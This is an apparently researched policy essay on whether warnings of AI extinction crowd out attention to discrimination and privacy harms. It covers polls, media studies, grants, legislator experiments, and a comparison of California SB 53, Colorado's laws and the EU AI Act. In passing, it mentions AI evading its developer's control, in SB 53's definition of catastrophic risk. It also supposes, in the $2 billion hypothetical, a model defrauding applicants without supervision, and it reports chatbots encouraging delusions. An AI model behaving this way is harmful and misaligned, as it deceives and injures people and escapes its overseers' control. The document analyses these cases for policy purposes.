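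Another explanation is that respondents who have just agreed that the government should do something about dangerous AI may agree that it should do something about biased AI simply to be consistent. A legislator who supports a law on frontier AI is under no such pressure when a bill on hiring comes up a year later. Favourable answers in a questionnaire also don't mean that anyone will act on them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation.

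### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists have studied a similar question about climate change. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others. Researchers were able to test this when COVID-19 suddenly gave people a new threat to worry about.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020 and likewise found little sign that their concern about the climate had diminished. During the pandemic, respondents still considered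 climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19.

If AI is similar, Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, which was the least likely thing to change. People may keep worrying about discrimination while they read, search and talk about it less, and a rights group needs journalists and legislators to act on that worry. But the comparison is imperfect, because a virus and the climate are separate subjects, while bias and extinction are both about AI, so a reader who looks up one may come across the other.

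### What people searched for in 2023

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to the safety side, looked for evidence that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Many people had already argued over whether existential risk was a distraction, but he complained that hardly anyone on either side had checked. His five kinds of evidence were new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI-ethics advocates, grants to their organisations, and a comparison with environmentalism. He thought each was weak alone, but that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction argument.

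Search data are hard to interpret because interest in everything to do with AI rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If searches for "algorithmic bias" and for extinction rise together, ChatGPT may have caused both increases. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both investment in AI and talk of existential risk, though critics sometimes blame the talk for the investment. Grunewald therefore uses a model in which general interest in AI affects interest in existential risk and in each of 14 other topics, and estimates how much interest in existential risk adds to interest in each topic. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a topic's search numbers normally vary.

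| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

The interval excludes zero for only four of the 14 topics, of which two rose and two fell. Grunewald mentions copyright as the topic that may have declined, but by the same standard "AI ethics" fell slightly too. The estimate for algorithmic bias, the topic closest to the rejected job applicant, is positive, but its interval includes zero.

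This all assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, and Grunewald admits that the model is not accurate. For example, Bender was one of the best-known critics of the pause letter, so people who read about the letter had a reason to look her up. They may have learnt something about biased language models, or only that two groups of experts were quarrelling. As a check, Grunewald ran the model on prominent safety researchers. Interest in existential risk appeared to increase searches for most of them, as expected, but to slightly reduce searches for Paul Christiano.

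Follower counts have similar problems. Advocates of AI ethics gained followers faster during and after the coverage of existential risk in spring 2023, with sudden jumps for Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. But follower counts are only a rough measure of how much attention an advocate gets, and that attention is only a rough measure of how much attention discrimination gets.

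Grunewald was least sure of the environmental comparison. AI safety advocates often say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from bird deaths. He replied that air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and that perhaps someone should complain that climate change gets more attention than air pollution.

### What the news covers

Some media critics think journalists divert attention from problems such as discrimination and inequality by emphasizing possible extinction. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes the work of one of them, the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. Articles that emphasize extinction do exist, but counts of media coverage suggest that they are a small part of it.

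*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an international study of news about AI, found that existential risks made up 7.24 percent of the coverage, far behind risks to society and to legal rights. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of opinion pieces and other arguments in the Swedish debate, found that emphasis on short-term risks had grown since ChatGPT's release and that long-term risks hardly appeared. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) reports that three leading American newspapers emphasized everyday uses and current effects of AI more than speculative futures.

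*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the most detailed count of the AI harms mentioned in news articles. It used a language model to find and sort the harms in 12,385 articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, 20.2 percent of these articles mentioned discrimination or toxic content, and 20.0 percent mentioned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The second category includes chatbots with easily broken safeguards as well as loss of control, so the share that mentioned catastrophe must be smaller. Economic, social and environmental harms came up in 37.3 percent. Privacy and security was among the least covered categories in all six countries.

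These figures show that other topics were still covered alongside extinction, and that stories about jobs were a bigger threat to coverage of privacy than stories about extinction were. But the figures combine almost three years of coverage, so we can't tell from them whether stories about extinction replaced stories about bias. They also leave out most articles behind paywalls.

More coverage of discrimination may not help rights groups, either. American outlets on the right mentioned discrimination or toxic content in 36.1 percent of their articles about AI harms, compared with 24.9 percent for outlets on the left. The right-wing articles included complaints that an image generator had drawn the Founding Fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. The left-wing articles covered a mortgage algorithm that discriminated against applicants of colour and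 the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition error. Counting only the word "discrimination" would group these together as the same concern.

Changes over time are more useful for testing displacement. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) describes trends in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. Reports of discrimination fell in 2025 even though total incidents rose. Rights groups had feared such a decline, but the subjects that grew were malicious use of AI, mainly for scams and disinformation, and chatbots encouraging delusions, rather than extinction or pandemics. Reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, and reports of chatbots encouraging delusions had risen by less. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most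 frequently reported systems. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake videos have outnumbered all three combined.

Some present harms may therefore be drawing attention away from others. A fake video of a politician or a child is easier to report than a pattern of rejections that appears only in an employer's records. Simon Mylius, who helped build the tool that sorts the database, told Booth that problems with privacy and rights are less obvious in any single incident but add up to significant harm.

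The trend is uncertain, partly because researchers have not fully validated the sorting tool and the database contains only incidents that somebody reported and somebody else submitted. Fewer reports of discrimination could mean less discrimination, but it is at least as likely that journalists lost interest in it. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also finds that some themes are losing coverage relative to others. A falling share is weaker evidence than a falling count, because shares add up to 100 percent. If articles about deepfakes double and the number about bias stays the same, bias's share of coverage falls.

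### Committees and governments

Evidence on legislatures is scarcer, and researchers can't get it by experiment because they can't randomly assign parliaments to see warnings of extinction. Grunewald's main example of policymakers still addressing present harms was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which came five months after the extinction statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. At the British government's AI summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risks were related to existential risk, and the other dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness together. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but the organisers had said in advance that existing international and national processes were a better place to deal with bias and misinformation.

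Donald Trump rescinded the executive order in 2025, so it no longer shows that the two causes can advance together in Washington. The reason was hostility to regulation, not that concern about one kind of risk had crowded out concern about the other. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the new administration dismantled Biden's policies as barriers to innovation, which affected work on both kinds of risk.

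The narrow federal bills of 2024 to 2026 look more like a case of catastrophe warnings crowding out concern about present harms. But to show that these bills hurt their cause, rights groups would have to argue that Congress would otherwise have passed a law on hiring software, and there is little sign of that.

American states have been much more active, going from one AI law in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. Thirty-one states have also set up committees to study AI. Migineishvili and colleagues read all 18 reports these committees had published, nearly all since 2023, and compared them with a database of risks researchers discuss.

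| Risk | Share of research sources | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Misinformation | 46% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 13% |
| AI pursuing its own goals, in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

The committees mostly wrote after the pause letter and the extinction statement, yet most of them mentioned discrimination and none mentioned AI with goals of its own. This suggests that warnings of extinction were not drawing their attention away from bias. Committees can also matter to legislation. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research that found states with AI committees more likely to pass consumer-protection laws.

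Counting mentions, though, gives a single sentence about biased data the same weight as a chapter. The reports also spent considerably more space on AI's benefits than on its risks, and 11 of the 18 committees wanted to understand how AI could help their state's economy. A legislator who neglects hiring bias may well be thinking about jobs and investment rather than catastrophe. Dhanaraj Thakur, who co-wrote the study, works for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which signed the 2024 letter asking the government to start with present harms, so the study is not an attempt by safety groups to defend themselves.

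*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines what politicians in 33 parliaments say about AI and work. Here too, the competition for attention comes from other present harms. Job losses and insecure incomes made up 53.1 percent of what the politicians said about threats. When they talked about regulation, the leading topic was copyright and the protection of creative industries, at 36.1 percent, ahead of the use of algorithms to manage workers. The study covers only work, so it doesn't show how much time the same parliaments gave to catastrophe.

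Narayanan separates individual opinion from the influence of organised coalitions on policy, and thinks the distraction argument has failed for policy too. In his view, the safety and ethics camps have repeatedly benefited from each other since Biden's order, despite being generally unwilling to work together. The state reports are consistent with this, but they show only that bias stayed on the agenda, not that fear of catastrophe helped put it there.

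### What foundations paid for

Grunewald also listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations that work on present harms: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute. He concluded that such groups did not seem to find it harder to raise money after the spring of 2023. The grants in his table rose slightly in total, from $3.07 million in 2021 to $3.28 million in 2023.

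New grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $0.57 million in 2021 to $1.83 million in 2023, while those to Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute fell from $2 million to $1.1 million. Warnings of extinction aren't needed to explain either change. The grants cover two to five years, so a foundation that paid for several years in 2021 had less reason to pay again in 2023.

The $200 million that Harris announced from ten philanthropies had no timetable, but it suggests that rights groups had more funding than the grants to three small organisations imply. To find out whether fear of catastrophe reduced that funding, a researcher would have to look for foundations that moved money from rights to safety, or programme officers who turned down a rights group because they had decided to fund safety.

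Grunewald warned that 2023 was too early to judge, because a foundation can take many months to approve a grant and longer to change its priorities. In August 2023, Ford gave Gebru's institute a two-year grant and the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant, so they were due to end in August 2025 and August 2026. Ford's decisions on whether to renew them, and for how much, are a better test than the original awards, because by then its staff had heard two or three years of warnings about extinction that could have changed their minds.

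## Which messages gain supporters and which divide them

Even if a warning of catastrophe leaves people as worried about discrimination as before, it could still be a poor way to win votes for a rule on hiring software. It might persuade nobody, persuade some people but put off others, or win over outsiders while leading an advocacy group's own supporters to distrust the speaker.

The first two failures can produce the same average result. Suppose 50 of 100 voters support a rule that makes employers test their hiring software. One leaflet changes nobody's mind, and another wins over ten Republicans and loses ten Democrats. Support stays at 50 either way, but the second leaflet changes who supports the rule, which could matter a great deal in a legislature that one party controls. A survey of voters may miss the third failure because a rights group's members and donors are a tiny share of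 the public.

### Eighteen messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the most direct test of persuasion. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

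Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, so every message appeared about 3,500 times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, scores a message by how often people pick it as most compelling rather than least compelling. A score of zero means that they picked it equally often as each. Respondents can't rate everything highly, as some participants may have done in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

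Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons did moderately well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. According to the study's summary, it was the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

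The test did not include bias or privacy, so it provides no evidence that messages about discrimination persuade people better than messages about catastrophe. The closest theme it tested was inequality, which finished in the lower half, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to it most strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues mention AI bias elsewhere, saying that, like extinction, it may seem abstract and far from daily life.

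The ranking also measures only relative appeal. The message in last place may still persuade people, and someone who picks it as least compelling may be bored by it or dislike it. The ranking also doesn't show what people would demand. Someone moved by a message about jobs might sign a petition for retraining but have no interest in how employers use software. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

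The forced choice probably explains why extinction does so badly here and so much better in ordinary polls. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In a survey of five countries in June 2025, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. Ordinary polls let people say they are worried about both, but when people have to choose which would get them to act, they choose jobs.

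A longer argument can change minds about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent, and afterwards 96 percent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But the audience members had chosen to attend, and half of them already put the risk at 50 percent or more. Estimates changed least among those who knew the subject well. The results also don't show whether people who leave more afraid of extinction will support a rule on job applications.

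Both studies predate the Hugging Face break-in, which may have made such messages more persuasive.

### Who needs whose issue

The message test came from people who worry about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In a footnote, they say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and suggest that this makes them unusual. Their result is somewhat more believable because they had no obvious wish to find that extinction came last. But they had already decided from earlier research that jobs and relationships were promising themes, and they describe the test as validating that view.

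One proposal reverses the linking strategy. A campaign would start with concerns about jobs and children, make AI a subject that politicians cannot ignore, and use that pressure to win rules such as independent audits and safety tests before release, which could also reduce catastrophic risk. Its proponents compare this with the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came to be treated as one issue, "the environment". They admit that a campaign might instead achieve only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

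If these results are right, safety groups need to talk about present harms more than rights groups need to talk about extinction. Baum reached a similar conclusion in 2018, when far fewer people discussed extinction by AI. But the popular messages about present harms in this test were not about the issues that rights groups mainly work on. A safety group that followed the results strictly would approach trade unions and parents' organisations before a civil-rights group.

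Google searches show a similar pattern. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British summit. They rose in August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. One family's story seems to have led more people to look up regulation than two years of warnings from famous scientists, though the researchers acknowledge that search data are volatile.

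Rights groups could try presenting discrimination as a jobs issue to gain some of the same appeal. The English tutor's complaint is about discrimination, but also about a woman who could not get work because of a computer. People aged 65 and over responded especially strongly to the messages about jobs and children, and many of them would understand the problem with an age limit at once. This test did not measure whether a story about an unfair rejection works as well as one about mass lay-offs.

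Messages about weapons of mass destruction, one kind of catastrophic risk, did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. That fits Ted Cruz's interest in a bill on biological and nuclear threats, and it suggests that "catastrophe" covers at least two messages with different audiences. A rights group seeking Republican votes would do better to warn about weapons than about runaway machines. But a pathogen is also the danger that least resembles a biased hiring decision, so the audience might reasonably ask how the two are connected.

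### Emails to 7,300 legislators

Legislators, who vote on bills, may respond to different messages than the public does. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story, expert information or, as a control, only some background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

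The emails linked to further reading and included an invitation to a webinar for legislators. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, about 134 would have engaged with a story.

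The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones. According to a later article, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), this held regardless of party. One story was about growing competition with China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Offices were more likely to respond if their state had not yet legislated on AI or if their legislature had more staff and resources.

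This is encouraging for rights groups, because a true story about one man got the attention of both Republicans and Democrats without mentioning catastrophe. But the experiment did not include a catastrophic message, so it doesn't show whether a message about extinction would have attracted more clicks or fewer. Legislators who click also may not vote for new rules. One may open a fact sheet on facial recognition because he intends to defend the police.

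In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff used statistical models of what the public and federal policymakers said about AI over time. He found that public discussion influenced policymakers' messages only when it concerned the economy, not when it concerned ethics. Politicians may therefore be willing to read about a wrongful arrest without following the public's lead on the subject, which is a reason for caution about ethical messages and another reason to favour messages about jobs.

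### What different Americans worry about

Any message has to work with the concerns people already have. In February and March 2026, YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 American citizens how concerned they were about the effects of technology on various parts of life. The table gives the percentage who were very concerned.

| Effect of technology on | All | Democrats | Republicans | White | Black | Hispanic | Under 30 | 65 and over |
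|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy | 54 | 56 | 51 | 55 | 54 | 54 | 48 | 65 |
| Children's development | 50 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 46 | 48 | 46 | 51 |
| Government surveillance | 50 | 59 | 42 | 52 | 46 | 48 | 52 | 54 |
| The job market | 30 | 37 | 21 | 28 | 37 | 35 | 40 | 28 |
| Economic inequality | 27 | 35 | 15 | 25 | 41 | 27 | 28 | 24 |
| Discrimination | 26 | 38 | 15 | 23 | 43 | 30 | 25 | 30 |

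Privacy worries people in the two parties about equally. The five-point gap between them could easily be chance, since each party's figure is based on a few hundred people. The 23-point gap on discrimination is unlikely to be chance. Black respondents were nearly twice as likely as white respondents to be very concerned about discrimination, while concern about privacy barely differed by race.

In polls specifically about AI, most Americans expect it to harm privacy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 74 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security. The parties differed more on jobs, where the figures were 66 and 50 percent. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that about seven in ten Americans expected AI to make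 their personal information less secure, while 3 percent expected the opposite.

Even on privacy, YouGov's respondents divided by party when asked about government surveillance, perhaps because a Republican was president. Trust in regulators also seems to depend on who is in office. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2026, while among Democrats it rose by 20 points to 74 percent. Voters who agree that AI threatens their privacy may still disagree about whether a federal agency should protect it.

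YouGov also asked how concerned people were that a technology will end the human race. Forty percent were very concerned (14 percent) or somewhat concerned (26 percent), compared with 57 percent for discrimination and 83 percent for privacy. The question did not mention AI, so some of the 40 percent may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55 percent included nuclear war when asked to choose the most likely causes of human extinction.

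These figures suggest that the linking strategy has a fairly small audience among the general public. Privacy campaigners have little to gain, because concern about privacy is already twice as common as concern about extinction. A campaign on discrimination could gain only people who fear extinction but are not already concerned about discrimination. If the two worries were unrelated, that would be 43 percent of the 40 percent, or about 17 in every 100 adults. If they were correlated at 0.28, as in Daniel Friedrich's student survey, it would be about 10. Some of those people would not accept the connection, but even ten voters in a hundred could decide a close election. The proportion among legislators may be different.

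In the YouGov poll, Black Americans were the most worried about discrimination, but they are somewhat less pessimistic than white Americans about AI as a whole. Gottfried and colleagues found that 43 percent of white adults expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 36 percent of Hispanic, 35 percent of Black and 24 percent of Asian adults. A message that treats all advanced AI as a menace may therefore appeal less to Black Americans than one about particular unfair decisions.

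Nearly half of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 35 percent of those 65 and over. Much of the younger group's worry is about work. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in June 2026.

Countries are harder to compare because the survey questions differ. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 European Union poll in which 84 percent of people wanted AI at work to be carefully managed to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent. In the same poll, more than 60 percent viewed AI and robots at work positively, so at least in Europe, people can want privacy rules without fearing the technology.

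### Idaho removes a clause

People who share a concern in a poll may not agree on a law, but American states offer some evidence about what happens when legislators debate privacy and discrimination. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, then studied AI laws in three states. Seventy percent of the Democrats and 61 percent of the Republicans said they would support legislation on privacy. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, so the laws are better evidence than the survey.

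In 2019 Greg Chaney, an Idaho Republican, proposed a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. It would have required proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that such software could introduce racial bias, and opponents answered that the problem was theoretical. Chaney and his allies then began to talk about transparency instead. The bill narrowly cleared the committee, lost its bias requirement, and passed both chambers with support from both parties. The final version gave the public access to the documents behind the software, even those a company might call trade secrets.

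The pattern recurred elsewhere. In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews, with support from both parties. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. A 2021 Colorado law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 Colorado restricted facial recognition, partly over concerns about racial bias, and some Republicans who had opposed the insurance law voted for the restrictions.

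These bills differed in more than their subject. The Illinois amendment placed more requirements on employers than the original law did, and Republicans might have objected to new paperwork on any topic. In Colorado, ten insurance associations sent witnesses against the first bill, while only two witnesses opposed the second and six academics supported it. Jacobson and colleagues also chose only bills that became law. Still, the facial recognition law was fairly strict and won Republican votes, which suggests that the subject mattered as well as the burden.

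AI as a whole has not yet become one party's issue. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll in which 57 percent of voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and most trusted neither party to deal with it. Racial discrimination has divided the parties for much longer, and the 2025 "woke AI" order linked that dispute more closely to AI. The 2021 click rates, which showed emails with an ethical message doing equally well with both parties, may therefore be out of date.

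Idaho's solution has an obvious drawback for a rights group, because the legislators agreed only after giving up the duty to show that the software was fair. But a defence lawyer who can read the documents can still look for bias herself, and the English tutor's main difficulty was finding out why the company had rejected her. A campaign for openness might therefore give people some of the evidence they need under existing discrimination law, and keep Republican votes that a campaign about racial bias would lose.

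### Two warnings in one appeal

In her London speech, Kamala Harris presented extinction and discrimination together, which is the kind of appeal the linking strategy needs. Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor Schiff and Schiff tested such an appeal. Friedrich came closer with a student survey, but did not try to persuade anybody.

A proper test would need four groups. One would read nothing about risk, one would read about a biased hiring tool, one about catastrophe, and one about both. Everyone would then say whether employers should have to test their hiring software. Suppose support is 50 percent in the first group, 54 percent after the story about bias, and 51 percent after the warning of catastrophe. If the two effects add up, support should be 55 percent in the group that read both. Support of 60 percent would mean that the messages strengthen each other, while 52 percent would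 mean that adding catastrophe had weakened the story about bias, perhaps because a rejected job applicant seems unimportant compared with a catastrophe.

The researchers would also have to report the parties separately. A combined result of 55 percent could come from small gains in both parties, or from large gains among Democrats and losses among Republicans. The existing studies show that discrimination divides the parties in polls and in some votes, but they don't show that a message about it caused the division. They show even less about extinction, since a low score in Trippenbach and colleagues' test could come from people who were indifferent or annoyed.

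### Losing existing supporters

None of these studies measured whether a message makes a group's allies trust it less. "Stochastic Parrots" was cited in a letter about runaway AI, and the researchers who wrote the paper plainly disliked that. But they are prominent and have published views, and ordinary members of a rights group may not care. Some might even be relieved that their organisation has started to take the larger danger seriously.

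A rights group that warns of extinction from AI could sound like the companies it has spent years criticising, because AI executives are among the best-known people to have given that warning. This could be a problem, since about six in ten Americans told Gottfried and colleagues that they were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

An organisation could test quite cheaply how its members respond to warnings of catastrophe. It could send half of them a fundraising letter about biased hiring software and the other half the same letter with a paragraph on catastrophe, then compare how many give money and how many cancel. Losing members could matter even if the paragraph worked well on the public, because a few hundred committed people who write to legislators may be worth more than several thousand who mildly agree with a survey question.

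Safety groups that follow Trippenbach and colleagues' advice run the same risk in reverse. Parents who join a campaign about chatbots and children may feel used if they learn that its organisers were mainly worried about extinction, and donors who gave to prevent extinction may wonder why their money is funding one about chatbots.

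## Whether the same rules address both kinds of harm

If one rule protected people from both pathogens made with AI and biased hiring software, campaigners would hardly need to choose which harm to emphasize. Safety groups and rights groups could support the rule for their own reasons and say so openly. Four laws written since 2024 help test whether such rules exist.

### Two American states and the European Union

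SB 53 is California's 2025 frontier law. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
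- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The largest developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed discrimination rather than catastrophe. It required developers and deployers of systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), it will never take effect, because the governor signed a replacement weeks before its start date of 30 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement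 drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), employers and other deployers instead have to tell people about the software and offer those who are turned down a chance to correct their data and ask for a human review.

The EU addresses both kinds of harm in one act, but with separate sets of duties. One set applies to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The other applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the act describes as having systemic risk.

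| | California SB 53 | Colorado 2024 | Colorado 2026 | EU, high-risk uses | EU, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duties | Developers of models trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Harm in view | Mass death or loss from three kinds of act | Unlawful discrimination | Any adverse decision | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Large-scale harm, including to fundamental rights |
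| Testing | The developer's own risk assessments | Yearly impact assessments by deployers | None | Checks before sale, including for biased data | Evaluations, including adversarial tests |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 90 days of discovery | None | Yes | "Without undue delay" |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Never took effect | Starts 1 January 2027 | Hiring rules start 2 December 2027 | In force |

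Of these duties, only those aimed at the most capable models are in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, explains that the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI might also delay Colorado's replacement statute. Older laws against discrimination apply in the meantime, but they predate these four.

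### A loss of $2 billion

Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, and hundreds of employers use it. After an update, the tool wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants, who each lose $20,000 in pay before they find other work, for a total of $2 billion. Suppose also that all four laws are in force and apply to everyone involved.

The loss is twice SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but SB 53 does not cover it. The applicants would first have to show that they had lost property. A lawyer might argue that the lost wages count, because the definition includes "intangible property", but people do not normally own the wages from a job they were never offered. The applicants would also have to show that 100,000 rejections by hundreds of employers were a single incident, which is at least arguable if one update caused them all.

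The list of three acts is a bigger obstacle. The tool did not attack a computer system, do anything resembling the listed crimes, evade anyone's control or help anyone make a weapon, so even a loss of $200 billion would not count. The definition would also exclude a case in which an insurer's software wrongly refused treatment to thousands of patients and 60 of them died, even though the number of deaths would be above the threshold.

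Whether the losses count depends heavily on that list. Suppose the model, working without supervision, had instead tricked the same 100,000 people into paying $20,000 each for jobs that did not exist. That would be theft by false pretense, and the same $2 billion in losses would count if a court treated the fraud as a single incident.

Under the other laws, the outcome depends on whether the tool went wrong because it marks down older applicants or because it cannot read two-column CVs, whoever sends them.

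| Law | The tool marks down older applicants | The tool misreads two-column CVs |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Colorado 2024 | Duty of care; report to the attorney general; reasons and appeal | Reasons and appeal only |
| Colorado 2026 | Notice and human review; suits under existing discrimination law | Notice and human review |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties; counts as a serious incident | High-risk duties; probably not a serious incident |

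Colorado's 2024 act fits the age version well. The employers' yearly assessments should have looked for this fault, and a company that discovered it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. But the duty of care covered only unlawful discrimination, so rejecting 100,000 good applications at random would not have breached it unless two-column CVs were more common in a protected group.

The 2026 act treats both versions alike. Each employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. An applicant can then ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 100,000 applicants asked and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 25,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 12 people. Hundreds of employers could probably manage that between them, but a single employer might call it unreasonable.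 More seriously, the act doesn't require anyone to look at the rejections together. Each applicant learns about her own case, so the attorney general may never hear that there was a pattern.

If an AI system malfunctioned and rejected a job applicant because of age, that would be a "serious incident" under the *EU AI Act* (2024). The Act uses that term for a malfunction that leads to a death, serious damage to health or property, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. EU law forbids age discrimination at work, and the definition has no minimum number of victims, so one rejected applicant could be enough.

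It is less clear whether the underlying model would also pose a systemic risk. The definition quoted in the EU AI Act's *Article 55* includes harm to fundamental rights that spreads from a model into the products built on it, which is the danger Brakel and Uuk described in 2022. But the risk must also be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", and much weaker software can reject people because of their age, as allegedly happened to the English tutor.

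### What each tool would have to measure

**Documentation.** The developer can describe a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards, but only the employer can report which features of a hiring tool it turned on and which applicants it rejected. Both Colorado laws require developers to inform employers and employers to inform applicants. California requires developers to publish their information and send some of it to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

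Some documents can still help address both kinds of harm. SB 53 requires developers to state a frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. If a developer warned against using its model for hiring decisions and a vendor did so anyway, a rejected applicant's lawyer would want to see that warning. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every general-purpose developer must publish a summary of training content. A privacy group could search the summary for signs that a company had used people's personal posts, and a safety researcher could look for virology papers.

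Rights groups and safety groups also face the same exceptions. California lets developers redact trade secrets, Colorado lets companies withhold them, and EU officials must keep confidential what developers give them. Both groups therefore have an interest in narrowing these exceptions, as Idaho did for software used in pre-trial release.

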